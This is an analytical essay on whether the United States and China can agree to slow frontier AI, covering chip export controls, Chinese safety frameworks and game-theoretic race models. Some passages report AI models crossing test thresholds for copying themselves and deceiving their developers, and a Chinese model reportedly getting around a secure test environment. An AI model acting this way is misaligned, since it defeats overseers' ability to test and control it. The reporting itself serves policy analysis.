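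Trump has both tightened and loosened restrictions on chip exports to China. In April 2025 his administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. That December, he announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 performs arithmetic about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so large licensed sales would give Chinese companies useful chips for frontier training.

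Supporters say the controls allow time for caution. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety and still be in front, while a country only three months ahead could not. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips was the one point he wanted them to remember. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

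The Cairo Review essay describes the same policy as a way of racing. It traces the controls to a belief that whichever country first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, and it argues that the controls have blocked cooperation on safety by treating China as the danger. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes," but the essay notes that he later advocated winning it.

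The two purposes would differ in whether the leader actually uses any of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Amodei wants Congress to require this, while Trump has described the lead as something to keep. The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The United States could do both if chip controls slow China more than safety rules slow American companies. But China would lose chips immediately and would have to trust the United States to be as cautious as it promised.

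Washington may be just as competitive as it was before the H200 sales. Werbach explains that Trump's advisers want the world to depend on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware," meaning that as much of the world's everyday AI use as possible should run on American products. On this view, selling chips to China is another way to win. Washington's willingness to sell them could still matter if it ever offered chips in exchange for Chinese restraint.

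### Does the United States act as one player?

The two-country game treats "the United States" as a single decision-maker. In practice voters, Congress, the states and rival companies all influence what it does, and they disagree.

Public opinion is more cautious than the president. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unsafe AI, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories from both left and right. In the institute's accompanying survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favored fast, unregulated development. The 64% figure does not show how many would still want a halt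 if China carried on.

Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centers. That would limit future computing power but leave companies free to train on the chips they already had. Other proposals in Congress concern China more than American laboratories. Amodei supports three of them: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

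AI companies helped persuade Washington that it was in a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Both men had money at stake, which is a reason to doubt their claims about the race's urgency, but Chinese models do follow American ones closely.

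Commercial motives could also lie behind the calls to slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed common limits, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, similarly complains that rules only large laboratories can afford would protect them from competition. But Amodei's delay did put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to hold back its own. An American company that holds back therefore risks losing ground to its domestic rivals, much as either country risks losing ground to the other.

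A national law could solve the problem at home, and the administration has already restrained companies without one. It used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress calls this a secret, de facto licensing system. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so in this respect Washington has restricted its own companies more than their Chinese rivals. That seems inconsistent with Trump's claim that safety rules would help China. The restrictions also show that a government that dismisses fears of an AI takeover may still restrict models for their hacking abilities.

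These limits applied to release, though, and the companies could continue to train. A training run inside the United States exports nothing, so a cap would probably need an act of Congress. Meanwhile, states are making their own rules. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. State attorneys general have also begun investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further.

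A lasting agreement with China would be difficult to secure because a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could sign a less formal agreement without Senate consent, but his successor could abandon it in 2029. Beijing would have to judge whether the United States would keep restraining its companies after Trump left office.

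## What would China gain or lose by restraint?

China would gain most from a limit that held back only the United States. A mutual halt would also help China somewhat, by making a decisive American advantage less likely and delaying hacking tools more powerful than today's. But it could keep China in second place. How much that would matter depends on what China wants from AI, which is disputed.

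### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear to be racing. They do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public." They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with their own interest in competitive policies.

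Chinese government policy mostly fits this view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe in "multiple races" and focus on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Joe Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan similarly found Chinese officials less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

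Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself and surpassing people. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Rendall and colleagues give such evidence little space, citing an October 2025 NBC News report on Chinese talk of superintelligence only in a footnote.

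In January 2025, Chinese state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That money could pay for chips, robots or hospital software as well as frontier training, so the fund's size is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. In April 2023, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

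Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, does not believe China is behind by choice. He notes that the heads of its top laboratories complain that they lack computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks money is also short. He told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, compared with $20 billion for leading Chinese companies that had gone public. The comparison evidently leaves out Alibaba, which is far larger and can fund AI from its other businesses. Still, a shortage of chips and money would make it hard to tell whether China wants superintelligence.

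China's open release of AI models is harder to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. If Beijing expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, it would have reason to stop its companies from publishing their best models, which American laboratories can download and study. Instead, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI initiative to the BRICS group of emerging economies in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues' argument that China is not racing is therefore better supported for the government than for the companies. They also warn that Washington's talk of a race could push Beijing into one.

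### The cost of stopping in second place

A pause by American companies alone would suit China. Its laboratories could use the time to catch up, although they would have fewer new American models to learn from. Under a mutual freeze, China would lose the chance to close the gap by training, while the United States would keep its better models and its much larger supply of computing power.

In the game described earlier, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each country. Suppose that an agreement that freezes China in second place is worth only 2 to China, and that racing while the United States holds back is worth 2.5. Racing is then China's better choice whatever the United States does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the agreement lets China reach the American level before both stop, which raises the value of mutual restraint back to 3. China would then prefer to keep the agreement if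 it expected the United States to keep it, as in the trust dilemma. China's choice changes because the terms of the agreement are different, even though its beliefs about the dangers of AI are the same.

A training cap at 10^25 FLOP would come closer to the second arrangement, because it would leave Chinese developers more room to grow than American ones. But the United States would have to let its lead shrink, which is hard to reconcile with Donald Trump's wish to keep it.

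In some respects, a halt might hurt China less than it would hurt the United States. If Beijing expects most of the benefit of AI to come from using it in factories and public services, it could get much of that benefit from existing models. American investors have bet more heavily on future models.

China has a diplomatic stake in continued AI progress. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. Beijing could keep these promises during a training halt. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt its diplomacy more, since free models are a large part of what China offers these countries.

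Beijing could also object that it should not have to bear the burden of a danger that Americans are creating. The Los Angeles Times asks whose responsibility it is to stop American companies if they are the only ones trying to reach AGI.

### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative" to limit a capability as "a trap." He was describing the other side of a negotiation, so his account could be unfair, but Chinese official texts contain the same suspicion. The day before Xi's July speech, a spokesman said that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*.

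Chinese experts have classed American export controls as an AI safety problem. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says the committee counts supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls among the "inherent" safety risks of AI. The committee's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. An American negotiator who offered chip controls as a safety measure would be proposing something the framework treats as a source of risk.

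Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind, even if Amodei's fear of losing control of AI is sincere.

Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, connects China's wariness of agreements with a stronger party to its memory of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. China signed the first of these in 1842 after losing a war to Britain, and had to cede Hong Kong Island, open five ports and pay a large indemnity. Being the weaker party does not always stop China from signing. In 1996 it signed a ban on nuclear tests, although its arsenal was far smaller than the American one. But when Trump wanted China to join nuclear arms talks in 2020, China's chief arms control official, Fu Cong, said China would gladly take part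 if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

American officials have the opposite complaint. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing asks for easier terms because it is behind, gets them, and leaves Washington feeling cheated, as happened after China joined the World Trade Organization. A training cap that let China catch up would reassure Beijing, but Americans could see it as the same maneuver.

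### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since 2024. The first version of the safety framework appeared that September, and its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian account of Reuters reporting. Four months earlier, Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly dismissed such fears as academic. Officials may have changed their minds, or the diplomats and regulators may never have agreed.

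The drafters have since described the danger as nearer. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In the Chinese preface to version 3.0, TC260 says AI already shows a tendency to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement. The committee calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the pace and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for slowing down.

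But the committee draws a different conclusion from it. The framework's opening principles make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and no chapter is devoted to limiting training. The framework is also guidance rather than binding law, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), though he added that regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies. A Chinese company could follow the framework and still train the largest model it could afford.

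The framework also covers misuse and political order. Its concerns, according to an OhmyNews commentary, include illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. The commentary concludes that China sees AI risk as technology escaping the order of state and society, while Americans see it as technology escaping human control. This overstates the difference, because the Chinese preface explicitly raises human control too.

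Binding rules deal with more immediate failures. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that in May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems.

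These rules concern loss of control, but mostly in cases where someone can still shut the agent down. A government worried about such cases may decide it needs better monitoring and permissions, and see no reason to stop training. The danger also no longer comes only from American models. Digi24 reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a secure test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026.

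China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has different priorities. That September he set out six risks in a magazine article, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarizes:

| Chen's six risks, in his order | What kind of danger it is |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes, rumors and online manipulation by "hostile forces" | Political order |
| Automated hacking, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples | Misuse |
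| Theft and leaks of secrets, including through foreign AI products | Misuse and state secrecy |
| Foreign monopolies and technology controls | Rivalry between states |
| Laws and ethical rules that lag behind AI | Social order |
| AI's growing role in warfare | Rivalry between states |

None of the six is AI escaping human control. Part of the reason may be that Chen's job is to guard against spies and political enemies. The remedies he proposes are also domestic, and include leadership by the Party, earlier warning of threats and a platform for supervising AI safety. He treats Mythos as a danger to China's critical infrastructure, which gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American models but no reason to limit its own.

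The Party's wish to control information could lead it to fear uncontrollable AI. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," so developers already have to show that their models stay within political bounds. Leaders who will not tolerate a chatbot that criticizes the Party have little reason to welcome a system that ignores everyone's orders, even if they doubt that AI could cause human extinction. But they might be eager for a very powerful system if their engineers assured them that it would obey.

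### Scientists and safety tests

Some prominent Chinese scientists share the fears of Western researchers who want a halt. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed the agreement.

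These statements are clearly about loss of control, but they come from scientists who chose to sign, so they cannot show how common the view is among Chinese researchers. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised." His group works to bring the two sides together, so he has unusual access to both but also a reason to stress what they share.

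The most detailed Chinese test results come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 it evaluated 18 models from China and abroad in seven areas of risk. For each area it set a yellow line, past which a model needs stronger precautions, and a red line, past which its development or deployment should be suspended. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for copying themselves or for deceiving their developers.

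The laboratory was therefore testing for both misuse and loss of control. It had also written down a condition for stopping, which is closer to a conditional treaty than anything a Chinese diplomat has said in public. But a research institute cannot order a company to stop, and the models it tested were at least a year older than those that caused the alarms of 2026.

### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

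On 14 September 2026, a Reuters reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for slower frontier development. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance and served no one's interest (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). He called for open and inclusive development but did not name Amodei, and he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

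Guo's Chinese wording was more ambiguous than the official English. In the version from the Hong Kong news service etnet, he objected to people spreading various "threat narratives" (散播各種威脅敘事). Etnet interpreted this in its headline as warnings about AI. Guo may also have meant warnings about China, since the reporter had mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security.

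The next day Bloomberg asked him to clarify, and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* records a much fuller answer. Guo said AI was developing at "an incredible speed," which made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control." He added that China was working to prevent misuse and cited the new safety framework. He still did not say whether anyone should slow down, and he did not mention biological weapons.

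In his second answer, Guo thus accepted the danger the American executives had described but proposed regulation as the response. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A moratorium negotiated only between Washington and Beijing would fit poorly with that position. But Beijing is willing to talk bilaterally, as its agreement to a dialogue later that month showed.

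After the Washington summit, China's tone became warmer. On 26 September a spokesperson called the advance of AI "an ongoing process" and said the parties could seek consensus as it evolved, according to Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that two days later Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said he wanted a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity." These statements leave room for later agreements, but none proposes slower training. Xi did not propose it either when he called for human control of AI at the summit.

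### How far public statements reveal private views

A spokesman's answer shows the position the leadership wants foreigners to hear, but not what Xi would accept in a private negotiation or how seriously he takes the danger. Chinese officials might exaggerate their concern to look responsible, or play it down to avoid giving Washington a reason to demand concessions. Sheehan says some Americans wonder whether China's emphasis on applications is a "fake out" for an AGI program "hidden in the mountains somewhere." No public document could settle whether such a program exists, although the Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders believe Beijing's guidance to companies reflects its real intentions.

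Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. The agent rules impose work on companies that Beijing wants to succeed, so at least some officials probably worry about agents that people cannot control. The evidence would be stronger if regulators enforced a mandatory standard against a leading developer, and stronger still if they delayed a Chinese frontier model because of how it behaved in tests, particularly if the delay let an American rival pull further ahead.

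Outside observers might not learn of such a delay. China relies on duties for developers, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, as Amodei has proposed for American ones. If a Chinese regulator told a company to stop a training run and did not announce the order, U.S. officials could easily think the company was continuing in secret.

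## Does self-interest force both countries to race?

Self-interest makes a race unavoidable only if at least one country would do better by racing alone than if both held back. Researchers who have modeled the contest broadly agree on that condition but disagree about whether it is met. Their answers depend heavily on how likely a rushed project is to lose control of its AI and how much worse that would be than losing to the rival, neither of which anyone can measure.

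### Cutting safety to win

The oldest of these models explains how competition reduces caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report; 2016 journal article), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

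A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes the win riskier. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. If nobody knows how capable any team is, this happens when:

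safety = µ / (enmity × number of teams)

Here µ is the range of possible capability, which is large when skill matters more than cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ at 1, two teams that are bitter enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 take every precaution, which removes the risk.

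If the two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close follower has to cut corners to stay ahead. Inspectors who checked a training limit could therefore do harm if they also revealed how close the race was. Rendall and colleagues worry instead that governments will know too little about each other. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each think they were stronger and go to war. Both concerns can be right, since the first is about laboratory accidents and the second is about miscalculation in a crisis.

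Armstrong and colleagues do not consider disasters worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, and they assume that some team always finishes. Their model can therefore explain why a race gets more dangerous, but it cannot predict whether governments would agree to stop it.

### Two speeds of development

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, offers a simple test of which game the two countries are in. In its model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to q. Acceleration by either country harms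 both by an amount, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − q. It gains (0.5 − q)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in this case a trust dilemma.

For illustration, let A be 10, B be 4 and q be 25%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 1.5. One country's payoffs are:

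| | If c is 1 | If c is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 7 | 7 |
| **It accelerates alone** | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| **It keeps to the baseline alone** | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| **Both accelerate** | 6 | 5 |

When c is 1, acceleration is better whatever the rival does. When c is 2, a country does best by matching its rival.

Caution is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, holding back does not reduce c. The case for restraint would be stronger if a second reckless project added to the danger. The RAND researchers list this as a possible extension.

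Governments can also revise their choices over time. If they play a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can reward cooperation in the round before it, and cooperation fails all the way back to the first round. Without a known last round, the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating. But AGI arrives only once, and a country that reaches it by cheating may leave its rival no chance to retaliate.

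Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance, here called r, of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, the countries earn interim returns, such as profits from ordinary AI products. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same at every pace, the researchers' condition for cooperation simplifies to:

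c > r(0.5 − q)(A − B)

In the example, cooperation in a single round is stable only if c exceeds 1.5. With repeated rounds, that threshold falls to 0.15 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and to 0.75 if the chance is 50%. A country that cheats gains a head start of only one round, which matters less while AGI still seems far off. On this reasoning, an agreement will be harder to keep if governments wait to negotiate until AGI is close.

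The result is less encouraging if acceleration also brings large profits before AGI arrives, and it assumes that the rival notices cheating within one round. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect incentives to favor acceleration until the two countries share a view of the danger and can check on each other. Somebody still builds AGI in their baseline, so it is not a moratorium.

### The argument for a trust dilemma

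*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two beliefs that lead people to favor an American race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should want to avoid a race.

They reason that AI would have to improve very fast for its first owner to gain a decisive advantage. If it improved slowly, rivals would see the danger in time to keep up or intervene. But fast improvement would be the hardest to control, since safety methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one, and there would be little time to invent new methods. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it.

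The country that raced would face two other dangers. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centers before the project was complete. The leader could avoid this risk only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could still win. At home, the few people who controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Katzke and Futerman are concerned about American democracy, but the Chinese Communist Party would also have reason to fear a small group with that much power.

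In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The 11% comes mainly from the low value they give to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a country would need to be 67% confident that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, so their argument gives no basis for choosing between the two values.

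One of the paper's examples calls for far more trust. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build one. The table and the example are both consistent with a trust dilemma, but an agreement would be far easier to reach in the table's case than in the example's.

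Their best point is that it is hard to believe in a weapon of almost unlimited power and also treat the risk of losing control of it as trivial. But a leader could consistently believe both that superintelligence would be extremely powerful and that his engineers would keep it obedient.

### How one set of payoffs becomes another

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. Their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes:

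| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting a decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The dangers of AI lower the value of a mutual race because speed leaves less time for safety work. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Even if AI did exactly what its users wanted, dangers such as misuse and preventive war would remain. But the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the added harm doesn't make either country less willing to race.

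Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be decisive. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's models. AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of protection against theft, where level 5 stops the most capable states. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence.

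At this point racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense. But racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Restraint would therefore match racing only if a country were completely certain that its rival would hold back.

Only the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, produces a trust dilemma. The higher value reflects the possibility that cooperation could support joint safety work and reduce the chance of war. A country then needs to be only about 33% confident that its rival will show restraint to do the same. Raising the value is the weakest step because those benefits depend on a working agreement, and whether the two countries could reach one is the question at issue.

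The step may not be necessary, though. The reduction in the value of racing alone does not include the chance that the lone racer loses control. If including it lowered the value from 3 to 2, the game would already be a trust dilemma, and a country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival.

They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they doubt any rival is. They think a country that races can convince the other that racing is necessary. The payoffs in these tables depend on what governments believe, and each government's conduct changes what the other believes.

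### How bad would loss of control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly loss of control must be before a pause serves a country's own interest. Their paper has not been through peer review. It is the most useful of these works for the question of a moratorium because it allows a disaster to be worse than defeat. Two countries, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine the result:

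- **Δ** is the capability gap. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe contest gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 it gets nothing.
- **C** is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty. When it is high, luck matters more and the gap matters less.
- **s** is the level of safety. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

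A country's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P(lose) × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C]

The first half covers what happens when the country wins. It gets 1 if its AI stays under control and loses C if not. The second half covers what happens when the rival wins, in which case the rival's level of safety determines whether there is a catastrophe. Both countries lose C in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

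If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives two thresholds. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B)) × P(rival wins) − 1

It should pause even if the rival races if:

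C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1) × P(rival wins) − 1

In both formulas, P(rival wins) is the rival's chance when the two countries make the same choice.

C is easiest to interpret when W is 1, so that victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. If C is 0, a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, which is as bad as Armstrong and colleagues allowed it to be. If C is 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice the drop from victory to defeat.

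### A worked example

Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds but do not list their values. The numbers below come from a separate calculation using their formulas, with s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

If two evenly matched countries both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82% and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. Above that level, mutual pausing is stable, but so is mutual racing. Pausing against a rival that races makes sense only when C exceeds about 8.9, and mutual pausing is then the only stable outcome.

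The researchers call the four possible situations "worlds." In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, the countries could settle into either a mutual pause or a mutual race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races, and in Safe Harmony both pause. The values of C that produce each world depend on the capability gap:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
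|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.1, the leader would join a mutual pause once C reached about 0.4, but the follower would not until C reached 2.8. If C is 1, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too, even though it would have kept to a mutual pause. This is why Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it.

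With a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses while the follower races. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader accepts those odds and pauses to avoid causing a catastrophe itself. The follower has little chance of winning by being careful, so it races despite the risk.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less or luck matters more. For two evenly matched countries, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then gives a country less of an edge.

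### Problems with the model

The word "pause" is misleading because when both countries pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. The model therefore compares a reckless contest with a safe one, not with a moratorium, during which nobody would win.

The difference matters most for the leader. With a gap of 0.1, it keeps a 73% chance of victory during a mutual "pause," which is why it is so willing to join one. A real halt would remove that chance. Suppose both countries stop, each values the halt at 0.5, and a country that broke it would be sure to win. Breaking the halt is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so C has to reach about 2.3 before either country prefers to keep it. If a government valued the halt at only 0.3, C would have to reach about 3.7. A threshold that high fits the Trump administration's reluctance better than the leader's threshold of 0.4 does.

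The 15% risk of catastrophe is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction were around 5%. They also looked at an older survey in which experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Those surveys covered how advanced AI would turn out in general, but the model requires an estimate of the extra risk that comes from racing. It sets the risk during a pause at zero.

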